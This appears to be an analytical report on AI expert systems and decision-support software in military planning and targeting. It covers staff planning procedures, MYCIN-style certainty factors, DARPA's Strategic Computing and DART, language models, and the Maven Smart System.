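# AI Expert Systems and Decision Support in Military Planning and Command to 2030

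## How a military headquarters makes decisions

Artificial intelligence in military planning and command means software that does part of a headquarters' work, such as sorting reports, estimating what an enemy is doing, proposing targets and drafting plans. Armies have long used computers for maps and supply tables, but software whose output is a judgement is newer. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes Russian and Ukrainian forces racing to speed up targeting and battlefield analysis with such software, and the United States and China investing billions in military and civilian AI. To tell whether the software helps, one has to know how a commander and staff work.

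### Commander and staff

A commander is the officer with legal authority over a unit. The commander's staff gather information, prepare options and write orders. An intelligence officer tracks the enemy, an operations officer runs the current fight, others handle supply, engineering, artillery or legal matters, and a chief of staff keeps them on schedule. Under the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), commanders can delegate authority to a subordinate or a staff officer but remain solely responsible for whatever their command does.

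Some decisions also stay with the commander in practice. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) lists several, including sending in the reserve, moving the boundary between two units, passing from one phase of an operation to the next, and using up anything irreplaceable. The staff prepares these decisions and makes many smaller ones itself.

Headquarters work at different levels of war. At the strategic level, governments decide with their most senior officers whether to fight, for what, and with which resources. At the tactical level, units fight single battles. At the operational level, between the two, planners arrange battles, movements and supply into a campaign. For example, regaining a lost province is a strategic aim. A headquarters that decides to cross a river in May, before enemy reserves arrive, and take the rail junction beyond it in June is working at the operational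 level. Getting a division across the river is a tactical problem.

### Seven steps to a river crossing

The U.S. Army plans using a seven-step procedure called the military decision-making process, which has had its own manual, *Planning and Orders Production*, since 2022. A corps might, for example, order a division of nine combat battalions to secure a river crossing within 72 hours so that another division can cross and continue the attack.

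The procedure begins with *receipt of mission*. The chief of staff assembles the planners, who collect maps and orders and work out how much time is available. By an old rule, a headquarters uses at most a third of that time and leaves the rest to its subordinates, so the division has 24 hours to produce an order and its brigades have 48 to act on it. The division sends a first warning order at once, because the brigades can start moving before they know the plan.

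In *mission analysis* the staff works out what the order requires, including tasks it doesn't state. The corps's order to "secure the crossing" implies that the division must bring bridging equipment forward and clear the hills from which enemy observers could direct artillery onto the bridge. In its staff guide, the U.S. Army gives the example of a headquarters that has to cross water but has no bridges, and which should ask its superiors for equipment or a different mission. The staff also writes down its assumptions, for instance that the river will stay low enough to bridge. An assumption has to be both likely and necessary for planning to continue, and unstated assumptions are often the most dangerous. The commander then states the purpose of the operation and approves the criteria for judging the options. The criteria are set before the options are developed because a staff that already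 favours one option can choose criteria to suit it.

Next comes *course of action development*. A course of action is one complete option for carrying out a mission, which a commander can choose, change or reject. Say the staff draws up two. In the northern one the division attacks straight across at a town with good roads. In the southern one a single brigade pretends to attack the town while the others cross at a wooded bend. Each has to pass five tests:

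- feasible: the division has the resources for it
- acceptable: the result is worth the cost and the risk
- suitable: it solves the problem, legally and ethically
- distinguishable: it differs significantly from the other options
- complete: it covers the operation from start to finish

The northern attack launched two hours later would fail the fourth test. To judge feasibility, the staff compares forces using another rule, that a deliberate attack needs three attackers for each defender. If two enemy battalions hold the far bank, six of the division's nine battalions must attack them, which leaves three for the deception and the reserve. The Army concedes that such comparisons are "subjective at best", because the count leaves out morale, leadership and fatigue.

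*Course of action analysis* usually means a war game, played in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. By the Army's planning figures, a moderately trained staff needs 30 to 45 minutes to set up the opening position, another 30 to 45 for the first turn and 30 for each turn after that. A four-turn game therefore takes two and a half to three hours. Gaming two courses of action takes five to six of the roughly twelve hours the division has for its last four steps. That leaves little time for a third course of action, or for testing the same two against a different enemy plan.

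The war game also produces a table of decisions that the commander may face later, each in the form *if* the enemy does this *and* our forces are in that state, *then* we act. If the enemy's tanks move towards the bend and fewer than two of our battalions are over the river, the commander sends in the reserve. (An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to the facts of a case, has the same form.)

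The staff then scores the options against each other in *course of action comparison*, but the scores can mislead. One common method ranks the options on each criterion, giving one point for first place and two for second, and picks the option with the lowest total. Suppose the northern attack burns one gallon less fuel, while the southern one results in a hundred fewer casualties. Each option ranks first on one criterion and second on the other, so they tie at three points. The Army's guide includes a similar warning that a gallon can end up equal to a casualty. It also offers a finer method, which gives the worst result on each criterion 0, the best 100 and the rest a proportional score. With only two options, they still tie, because each gets 100 on one criterion and 0 on the other. Weighting the criteria breaks the tie, but the weights depend on somebody's judgement of what matters.

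The commander makes that judgement. In *course of action approval*, the commander may accept or alter one of the options, reject them all or produce a new one, and also decides how much risk is tolerable. The corps commander must consent to any risk that could wreck the corps' mission. In the last step, *orders production, dissemination and transition*, the staff turns the choice into a written order, sends it to the brigades and hands the plan to the officers who will run the operation.

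Real headquarters often do less than this. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army handbook that draws on deployed units and training centres, repeatedly notes that units run short of time and leave steps out. Ike's *Bridging the Chasm* recounts that critics around 2000 thought the whole process too slow. The Army later added a quicker procedure for decisions during the fighting, but has otherwise responded to poor planning with more practice. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reports that staffs do better in large exercises when they have trained the full method beforehand. A commander who is very short of time may also order the staff to develop a single course of action, usually based on the commander's own experience, which leaves the staff with no alternatives to compare.

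### Mission command and the decision loop

The brigades will meet situations that the planners did not foresee, even when the order is good. Under mission command, a headquarters therefore gives subordinates a purpose and lets them decide how to achieve it. The division tells a brigade to take the ridge across the river by dawn *so that* the enemy cannot observe the bridge. If the brigade finds the ridge empty and the observers in a nearby village, its commander attacks the village instead, without asking for permission.

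The U.S. Army traces mission command to Prussian reformers who concluded, after Napoleon beat their army at Jena, that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of that staff from 1857, held that no plan was certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. NATO's version combines centralised intent with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* contains a fair objection to reading that too literally. Execution is decentralised even in the Russian army, where orders are rigid and detailed, so delegating execution means very little unless subordinates are also free to decide.

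Officers often describe this decision-making as a loop. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist, divided it into four activities: observe, orient, decide and act. Observing means taking in information, and orienting means making sense of it in the light of experience, training and culture. Boyd valued speed, but he gave the central place to orientation, because it shapes what people notice, what they decide and how they act. Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) is one of several works that object to reducing the loop to the popular lesson that the faster side wins. If the division's staff believes that the enemy is beaten, it will read vehicles leaving the far bank as a retreat. If the vehicles are in fact the start of a trap, a faster loop only gets the division into it sooner.

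Johnson also reports harsher critics, who argue that the OODA loop has little to offer outside air combat and similar tactical problems, and that nobody could test it as a theory. Its defenders reply that Boyd never meant it to be a theory. It seems safest to treat the loop as a vocabulary for describing decisions.

### Why officers use rules of thumb

The one-third rule and the three-to-one ratio are heuristics, rules of thumb that give a usable answer without weighing all the information. Officers use them because the information is incomplete, some of it is false, and waiting for more loses time. Psychologists disagree about how much harm heuristics do.

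In "Judgment under Uncertainty" (1974), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, or how well a case fits a stereotype, and that this causes errors in predictable directions. In one of their experiments, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although the number on the wheel was irrelevant. An early guess at the enemy's strength could similarly skew a staff's estimates long after better reports have come in.

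Kahneman later described many such errors as answering an easy question in place of a hard one. In the Vietnam War, for example, American headquarters could not measure progress, so they counted enemy dead instead. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and the count did not measure the enemy's will to continue. Gallitelli cites a later study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure.

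Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, thinks this picture is too gloomy. In a laboratory the experimenter knows the right answer, but in much of life nobody knows the probabilities or even everything that could happen. He argues that a simple rule can then do better than a thorough calculation. One rule that he and his colleagues studied, "take the best", compares two options on the most reliable clue and uses the next clue only if the first does not separate them. They tested it on twenty data sets against multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Regression was slightly better at fitting the cases used to build it, getting 77 per cent right against 75 for the simple rule. On new cases the simple rule was better, with 71 per cent right against 68, because regression, with many weights to adjust, had partly fitted chance patterns in the original cases.

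The margin is small, and neither the wheel-of-fortune experiment nor the twenty data sets involved an enemy. Still, the two accounts conflict less than the long dispute between their authors suggests. A heuristic works well when the clue it relies on is linked to the outcome, and badly when that link never existed or no longer holds. The three-to-one ratio is a decent guide if the coming battle resembles the past battles the rule is based on. Gallitelli notes that Christopher Lawrence found force ratios useful in a database of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991, but also that no one has rigorously validated rules of this kind.

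Gary Klein, an American psychologist, asked how experienced people actually decide. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents, expecting to find them weighing a favourite option against one rival. In about four out of five of the 156 decisions they examined, the commanders had compared nothing. They had recognised the fire as one of a familiar kind, and with the recognition came an action that usually worked. They ran it through in their heads, adjusted it if they saw a snag, dropped it only if they could not mend it, and took the first option that would do. Klein called these recognition-primed decisions. (The evidence is what people remembered afterwards, which may be neater than what happened.)

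This fits poorly with a procedure that compares several options, and Hammel, in *The 7-Step Model*, treats the two as competing candidates for the Army's future planning method. The U.S. Army quotes Klein in its doctrine and recommends combining the two, with analysis when there is time, experience when there is not, and a staff check on the commander's intuition where possible. Kahneman and Klein eventually agreed, in a joint 2009 paper, that intuition deserves trust where situations contain regular clues and people have had many chances to learn them, with prompt feedback on their mistakes. Fire commanders see hundreds of fires, but most officers will never cross a defended river outside an exercise, so the clues they learn to recognise are largely those the exercise designers put there.

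A decision-support system is software that gathers data and offers assessments or recommendations, while a person makes the decision. It could filter the division's reports, calculate its force ratios, play the enemy in the war game or score the two crossings, using rules written by specialists or patterns learned from data. A tired staff may accept its answer too readily. How do the quality of the decision and the commander's control over it change when software supplies part of this judgement?

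## How machines hold expert knowledge

Programmers put expertise into software in four main ways. They write it as rules, build it into a search through possible plans, have a program learn it from labelled examples, or train a program on enough text to answer questions about doctrine and draft an order. Rules came first and are still the easiest to follow by hand. Rule-based systems can also make a mistake that newer systems can make, and a rule-based example of it is small enough to check.

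### Rules and certainty factors

An expert system stores its knowledge separately from the program that uses it. The knowledge base is a list of if-then rules, which a programmer usually writes after interviewing a specialist. A general program called the inference engine takes the facts of a case, finds the rules whose conditions match them, adds those rules' conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. It can also start from a question, find the rules that would answer it, and prompt the user for the missing facts. The system outputs a conclusion and a trace of the rules behind it, which an auditor can read.

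Specialists are rarely certain of their rules. In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed a way to handle this uncertainty for MYCIN, an expert system that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, an account by MYCIN's builders, reports that the doctors they interviewed kept using words such as "suggests". So the builders attached a number between −1 and 1, the certainty factor, to most rules. Heckerman (2016) explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that this number measures how much the evidence changes a person's belief. A positive factor raises the belief and a negative one lowers it.

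Suppose the division from the river crossing is now defending a river, and its staff wants to know whether the enemy will cross within 24 hours. The knowledge base contains two relevant rules:

- If a drone image shows bridging vehicles near the river, the enemy will cross within 24 hours (0.6).
- If a brigade reports bridging vehicles near the river, the enemy will cross within 24 hours (0.5).

Both conditions hold. MYCIN's formula for two supporting rules is CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1), which gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves the belief 0.4 short of certainty, and the second closes half of that gap.

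But suppose nobody in the brigade saw the vehicles, and its intelligence officer was watching video from the same drone. The staff has one observation reported twice, so the support should stay near 0.6, or perhaps slightly higher if the officer noticed something the first analyst missed. The formula still gives 0.8, because it doesn't account for where a report came from. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths from the Chernobyl disaster. These reports should be less convincing once we learn that they all came from one source, but the certainty-factor model treats them as three separate discoveries.

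The error can change a decision. Another rule might assign 0.9 support to a crossing at the wooded bend if the enemy crosses within 24 hours. The engine multiplies values along a chain of rules, so it calculates the support for a crossing at the bend as 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, when it should be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the staff has agreed to send the reserve to the bend once the support passes 0.7, it will send the reserve there because of the duplicate report.

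Heckerman also worked out what the formula means in ordinary probability. A certainty factor (CF) of 0.6 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5, meaning the report is two and a half times as likely if the enemy is about to cross as if it is not. A factor of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 2. (For supporting evidence, CF = 1 − 1/ratio.) If the reports are independent, their ratios multiply to 5, which converts back to a factor of 0.8. Suppose the staff put the chance of a crossing at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, before either report. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5 to 4, a chance of about 56 per cent. With the duplicate removed, the odds are 2.5 to 4 and the chance is 38 per cent. On this reading, an officer who sees a certainty factor of 0.8 on a screen could easily mistake it for an 80 per cent chance.

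The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent both when the enemy is about to cross and when it isn't. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, had already judged that practical applications rarely meet the model's assumptions. His later article illustrates the difficulty with an unidentified aircraft. Among bombers, size and speed might be unrelated. But the other aircraft include small, fast fighters and large, slow transports, so within that group a small aircraft is more likely to be fast, even if size and speed are unrelated within each type.

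Rules can also push a belief the wrong way. Suppose the staff learns that enemy engineers are holding an exercise near the river. This makes it more likely that bridging vehicles are there, and a rule leading from vehicles to a crossing then makes a crossing seem more likely too. A person would conclude that a crossing is less likely, because the exercise explains the vehicles. Heckerman's remedy is a belief network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability for each link. Here, one arrow leads from the crossing to the vehicles, another from the vehicles to the drone image, and two more from the image to the two reports. The software can then calculate that the second report adds nothing. But somebody has to know that the reports share a source and draw the arrows accordingly, because the software can't work this out if the brigade's message doesn't mention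 the drone.

Even with independent evidence, the formula approaches certainty quickly. Ten rules worth 0.3 each combine to give 0.97. MYCIN's builders credit this observation to a researcher who was studying the formula for HASP/SIAP, a military program that interpreted sonar signals. The builders also had trouble with contrary evidence. In the early version, eight or nine supporting rules could raise a belief to 0.999, and one contrary rule worth 0.8 then cut it to 0.199, just under MYCIN's 0.2 threshold for using a finding. After the builders revised the formula, the same contrary rule left the belief at 0.99. A patrol that found no bridging vehicles at the river would have overturned the assessment under the early version but hardly affected it under the revised one.

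MYCIN's builders say it still made excellent decisions, but they concede that the model would have been more questionable if the program had needed to name a single best diagnosis rather than a group of leading candidates. A doctor can prescribe drugs against several likely bacteria, but a division commander with one reserve has to choose where to send it.

### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to build faster computers and useful AI. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, drawing on a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, attributes the programme's focus on military applications to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper. He thought a "technology base" meant little to people outside computing, and wanted applications with deadlines. According to War on the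 Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the Reagan administration wanted to challenge the Soviet Union through American enterprise, and the programme offered both new weapons and help for private industry.

Several of the applications were expert systems. Pilot's Associate was a set of cooperating programs for a fighter cockpit. Some monitored the aircraft's condition, assessed threats, revised the route and suggested tactics, while another chose what to show the pilot. It ran in simulators and did not enter service. AirLand Battle Management was closer to this report's subject, because its task was to help an Army corps staff draw up and compare plans. Corps staffs still do that work through the seven-step procedure.

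The Navy's planning aids, at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, came closest to daily use. One, the Force Requirements Expert System, tracked the readiness of ships and suggested a replacement when one dropped out. Rules suited this problem because the fleet already kept records of its ships, there were few possible replacements, and an officer could check a suggestion against those records.

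Air defence suited rules for similar reasons. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, note that Patriot, the Army's air defence missile system, and Aegis, the Navy's shipborne one, both contained expert systems when they entered service in the 1980s. If the operators switched on the automatic mode, the software could engage incoming missiles and aircraft without further orders. Its rules could use things that a radar measures, such as speed, height and heading, and there was too little time to consult a staff. (The accidents in which both systems were later involved have much to do with how crews used them.)

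### Why the rules stalled

Neither the fleet tools nor the air defence systems had to judge what an enemy commander intended. Attempts to extend rules to such questions ran into two limits.

One problem was that extracting knowledge from experts was slow. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and about 500 in its later version, and it still covered only a small part of medicine. Specialists often can't state what they know. Klein's fire commanders recognised a situation and acted, and a programmer who asked for their rules would have got rules reconstructed after the fact. Certainty factors made the interviews harder because they required experts to reason from effects to causes, and Heckerman points out that people are more comfortable reasoning from causes to effects. An engineer officer can probably estimate how often an army that is about to cross a river brings its bridges forward. It is harder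 to estimate how often forward bridges mean a crossing, because the answer depends on every other reason for moving them.

Experts also mixed likelihood with stakes. MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often kills and resists common antibiotics, so that the program would not miss it. An intelligence officer might likewise raise an estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 because a surprise crossing would be a disaster. If the commander, for the same reason, then sets a low threshold for moving the reserve, the two of them have counted the danger twice.

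The other limit was that these systems failed in situations their rules did not cover. If the enemy crosses a river on civilian barges and no rule mentions barges, the engine has no rule to apply. Adding one does not cover the next unexpected case, and the new rule may interact badly with the old ones. Heckerman notes that a safe set of rules would need one for every combination of observations. Three yes-or-no observations would require eight rules, and ten would require 1,024. Unlike a disease, an enemy can also deliberately exploit the rules. An enemy who guesses that bridging vehicles trigger the alarm can park some by the river and cross elsewhere.

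### DART and search

The military program that DARPA's supporters cite most often did not depend on a large set of rules. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American planners had to move a large force to Saudi Arabia. They kept the plan in a mainframe database that listed units and cargoes with their ports and dates. They simulated the movement, looked for late arrivals, changed the list and ran the simulation again. The procedure assumed that the plan would be stable before anyone moved, but the deployment began before it was.

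Hedberg (2002) credits Ted Kral, a manager at the technology firm BBN, with the idea of software to help plan the move from Europe. The result was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART. Among DART's functions, *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) lists editors for the deployment data, maps, settings for the capacity of ships, aircraft and ports, two transport models, graphs comparing capacity with requirements, and links to the mainframes. A planner could use this one tool to change an entry, run a model and see where cargo would pile up. It is debatable how much of the benefit came from AI rather than from a good editor and a map.

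Hedberg reports that Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, claimed DART repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI "in a matter of a few months". WordDisk's *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, a copy of an older Wikipedia article, gives a conflicting, slower timeline in which DART had repaid the investment by 1995, four years after its introduction.

The claimed saving is at least possible. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* gives a typical mission cost of $280,000 and an average of more than 100 missions a day, or $28 million daily. A saving of, say, half a billion dollars would equal about eighteen days of the entire airlift. But a separate automated system scheduled those flights, so DART can't account for all the savings there. It is also unclear what spending the savings had to repay. Strategic Computing alone added roughly a billion dollars to computer research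 over its decade, and much of that went into chips and parallel machines, which may or may not count as AI. Above all, nobody can observe what the deployment would have cost without DART. The claim comes from the head of the agency that paid for DART, and it seems best to treat it as a sign of satisfaction rather than an accounting result.

Planners wanted such tools and still do. Breaking Defense's *Air Mobility Command tries AI to speed up airlift planning* (2024) reports that new software takes five to ten minutes to do logistical calculations that can otherwise take hours or days. The five-to-ten-minute figure comes from Paul Selva, a retired general whose company makes the software.

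In DART, the planners changed the plan and the software tested it. A search or optimisation program can do both. Its inputs are a list of resources, a set of constraints and a way of scoring a plan, for example by how much cargo arrives late. The program generates candidate plans, discards those that break a constraint, scores the rest and keeps the best it finds. Checking every possible plan is usually impractical. Ten aircraft can be paired with ten targets in about 3.6 million ways, even before considering crews, tankers or timing. The program therefore uses heuristics. For example, it may first fill the mission that the fewest aircraft can fly, then swap pairs and keep every swap that improves the score. The resulting schedule is usually good, but often there is no proof that it is the best.

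Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to use this method for air operations, where planners now work through a 72-hour cycle to match targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers. They compare allocating aircraft to the daily routing of parcels by delivery companies, and expect software to cut that part of the cycle from 12 to 18 hours to a few hours. This is a projection, since the system they describe doesn't exist. The comparison is reasonable for the matching itself, although air planners also have to deal with moving targets and enemy fire, which parcel companies don't. The expertise lies mostly in the constraints and the score, because someone has to decide, for example, how many late pallets of food count as much as one late pallet of ammunition.

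### Learned models and language models

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by people. It can be used for tasks such as finding a bridging vehicle in a blurred photograph, where rules and search are of little use because nobody can write down what the vehicle looks like from every angle. Experts first label thousands of images. The program scores each image, compares its score with the label, and slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. After many repetitions, it can take a new image and return a label with a score, such as "bridging vehicle, 0.92". The experts' knowledge enters the model through the labels, so they don't have to explain how they recognised the vehicle.

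The score depends on the training images. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a model trained on pictures from winter or from Europe and then used to find tanks in a desert. A model trained on sharp images can also fail on low-resolution ones. Models can give a wrong label a high score, so 0.92 is not a certainty factor, nor is it a dependable probability unless somebody has checked it under the conditions of use.

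A language model is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents. It calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers enables the model to follow instructions. Training leaves part of the model's knowledge of doctrine spread through its weights, and the rest can be supplied with the question. Many systems first search a store of manuals and reports for relevant passages and add them to the model's input. A staff officer can therefore ask what the division's current order requires, even if it was written after the model was trained.

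Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, tested Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well, and kept the main points when they asked for other lengths and formats. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason. Newer models have since overtaken that one, and some of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually picks among likely words partly at random. It is still awkward for a headquarters if two officers ask the same question and receive different advice.

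An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps without a person ordering each one. The model receives a goal, such as finding out whether the brigades have enough fuel for the attack. It writes a database query, other software runs the query, and the result is added to the text the model uses to produce its next step. That step might be a calculation, a message asking a brigade for a missing figure, or a draft report. The agent can correct itself if a query fails, but if a query succeeds and retrieves last week's fuel figures, the agent may base every later step on them.

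### What present-day systems combine

A modern decision-support system generally uses several of these methods. *AI in Military C2-Systems*, by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues, divides such a system's functions into describing a situation, predicting what will follow and prescribing what to do. Learned models do much of the describing, language models handle text, and search or simulation can support the prescribing. The main United States military decision-support system, the Maven Smart System built largely by Palantir, also combines tools around a shared store of data.

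Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe how such a mixture could perform the planning steps. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the stated and implied tasks. Image models process pictures, and other learned models process data that arrive over time. The software lays a template of the enemy's doctrine over the terrain, adds the units that sensors have found, and estimates where undetected units are, marking those with dashed lines. A war-game simulation then plays several courses of action against the enemy's most likely one. Park and colleagues think a fairly simple rule-based program is enough to outline the area of operations, a step that relies on accumulated data rather than live reports.

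This is a design and not a demonstration. The claim that current AI can generate all possible courses of action, given adequate data, is hard to accept, because planners can vary the timing and route of every unit almost endlessly. The dashed lines raise a more practical problem. If the enemy departs from its doctrine, the template will show units in the wrong places, and the war game will still test the division's plan against those positions.

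Such a system can also report the drone's single sighting twice. An image model labels the bridging vehicles in the drone's picture, and a language model extracts "bridging vehicles sighted" from the brigade's message. Both entries reach the shared picture of the battlefield. Unless each entry records its origin, the software that estimates the enemy's intentions receives them as two separate sightings, as MYCIN's formula would.

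### Whether language models remove the old limits

Language models remove much of the labour of extracting written knowledge. A programmer no longer has to turn a manual into hundreds of rules, and a staff can supply a new manual on the day it appears. The models still lack most of what experienced officers never wrote down, and much ordinary data as well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the main obstacle to their proposed systems is getting access to information that individual units keep in slides and home-made spreadsheets, rather than writing the software. One of those systems would need Army supply reports, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Van Rijn and colleagues also count unstructured data among the main obstacles, although they expect language models to help with it.

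Experts still have to judge whether a language model's answers are right. This is easier than formulating rules, since an engineer officer who can't explain how to choose a crossing site can usually recognize a bad one. But a specialist who approves a rule knows what the system will do whenever the rule's conditions hold, while one who approves a language model's answer learns much less about how it will answer the next question. Testing therefore replaces the expert interviews of the 1980s, and it has to continue as the model and the enemy change.

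A language model handles situations outside the rules much better than an inference engine does. It can connect civilian barges with a river crossing even if nobody mentioned barges to it, and it handles odd wording, misspelt place names and situations that no programmer listed. It may even detect the duplicate sighting if both messages mention the drone.

Language models also have limits to their knowledge, but these are harder to see than an expert system's. An expert system without a matching rule often returns nothing, so the officer can tell that the case lies outside its knowledge. A language model will usually return a fluent answer whether or not the answer is well founded. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that tools to detect such failures automatically, or to warn operators when an error is more likely, are generally not yet available. In their own designs, they therefore give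 language models narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of an order that allies may read. They leave aircraft scheduling to optimisation software and the choice of weapons to experienced people.

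## From sensor data to target recommendations

Armies have taken decision-support software furthest in targeting, which means choosing what to attack, matching it with a weapon and a unit, and passing on the order. Much of that work is moving information from one person or program to another, which software can speed up. Mistakes in targeting kill people, so it matters at which step a person decides and what information they have.

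### One report through Maven

The division is still defending its river. At five past two, a drone photographs a bridging vehicle under trees on the far bank, within range of the division's rockets. In a July 2026 study published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define a decision-support system by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. Several of their examples come from the Maven Smart System and show roughly what would happen to the photograph.

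Maven first *ingests* the sensor data. The software combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). For example, an image model labels a vehicle, and Maven connects the label with other records about the same place, such as an intercepted radio signal or a report from a brigade.

Next it *generates* information for particular users. An air defender gets a list of threatening aircraft and the units that could intercept them. The officer in charge of the artillery gets likely threats, their priority and the units best able to engage each one. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a similar step in the 2026 war. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Maven identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed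 the direction of attack and the munitions. For the bridging vehicle, it might propose a particular battery and two rockets.

*Enable* refers to the displays and workflows that users build for themselves. The artillery officer could set up a map showing only bridging equipment within rocket range. Officers can also decide whether an analyst must confirm the vehicle before anyone picks a weapon, or whether the two steps happen at once. Doing both at once is quicker, but a rocket battery is then already waiting for the analyst's answer.

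A person approves the strike at this point. Maven then uses its *automate* function to send the target information and the fire order to the artillery. It *interfaces* directly with the program the Army and Marine Corps use to control their guns and rockets, so nobody has to retype the coordinates. Throughout the process, the *share* function lets the brigade and the neighbouring division see the same target on their own maps, without details they aren't cleared to see.

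According to published descriptions, the approving officer sees a map, a labelled object, and a suggested unit and weapon. The officer can judge the suggestion fairly well, because it concerns the division's own forces. It is harder to tell whether the object really is a bridging vehicle, or whether a family is sheltering beside it, because the display can show only what has reached Maven. The label may also be wrong. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites figures from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for people. The models have probably improved since then, but a gap that large is a good reason to have a person check the photograph.

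Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, such as the bridging vehicle, which nobody knew about that morning. Bases and buildings are usually "deliberate" targets, which analysts select in advance. Central Command (Centcom), the American headquarters for the Middle East, keeps a list of these targets that the United States has compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers check the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who notice something odd commonly ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. Maven also handles deliberate targets, but it may start from a database record that is years old.

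### From one corps to every command

Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone images. The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina, first tested the Maven Smart System in August 2020. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan said the test showed "the art of the possible", though Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that it did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting.

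In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Centcom's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, later said that machine learning had helped to identify them. According to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm from air strikes, this was the first time the American military had publicly said so about individual strikes. The Iraqi government said the strikes had hit civilian sites and members of its own security forces.

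Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, according to the director of the agency that analyses American satellite imagery. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences. (Each runs American operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or a field, such as transport.) On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to senior leaders that Maven would become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Aaj TV's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* (2026), which reproduces the Reuters report on the letter, says he expected the change to take effect by the end of September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes his reason, which was stable funding for development and integration.

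The Marine Corps followed on 1 October with a licence for the whole service, including the reserves. Until then, only certain commands could use Maven, and only on the Pentagon's network for secret material (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Marines have also replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application. The licence covers far more Marines than have been using the system. About 5,500 used it in the month before a training summit in August, or roughly 3 per cent of a service with some 170,000 active members. NATO bought its own version in 2025 for the command that runs its operations.

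Maven is also absorbing other software. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. That removes a good deal of retyping, but officers who once compared two programs may now have only one.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that it allowed 20 people to do the work of 2,000. It comes from a 2024 analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat it. They compare a 20-person team in the XVIII Airborne Corps in 2022 with the 2,000 personnel who did targeting work during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison covers the targeting cycle for artillery and missiles. They only project that gains of this size are possible in ammunition supply and air sortie planning.

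The comparison is of team sizes, and it is hard to tell how similar the two teams' work was. In 2003 the United States was invading Iraq, whereas in 2022 the corps was not fighting a war of its own. The 2026 study does not report the number of targets for either team or the share that turned out to be correct. It is also unclear who is included in each count. Albergotti describes thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists before a war. If the 2,000 include such people and the 20 do not, part of the reduction is only a change in who is counted.

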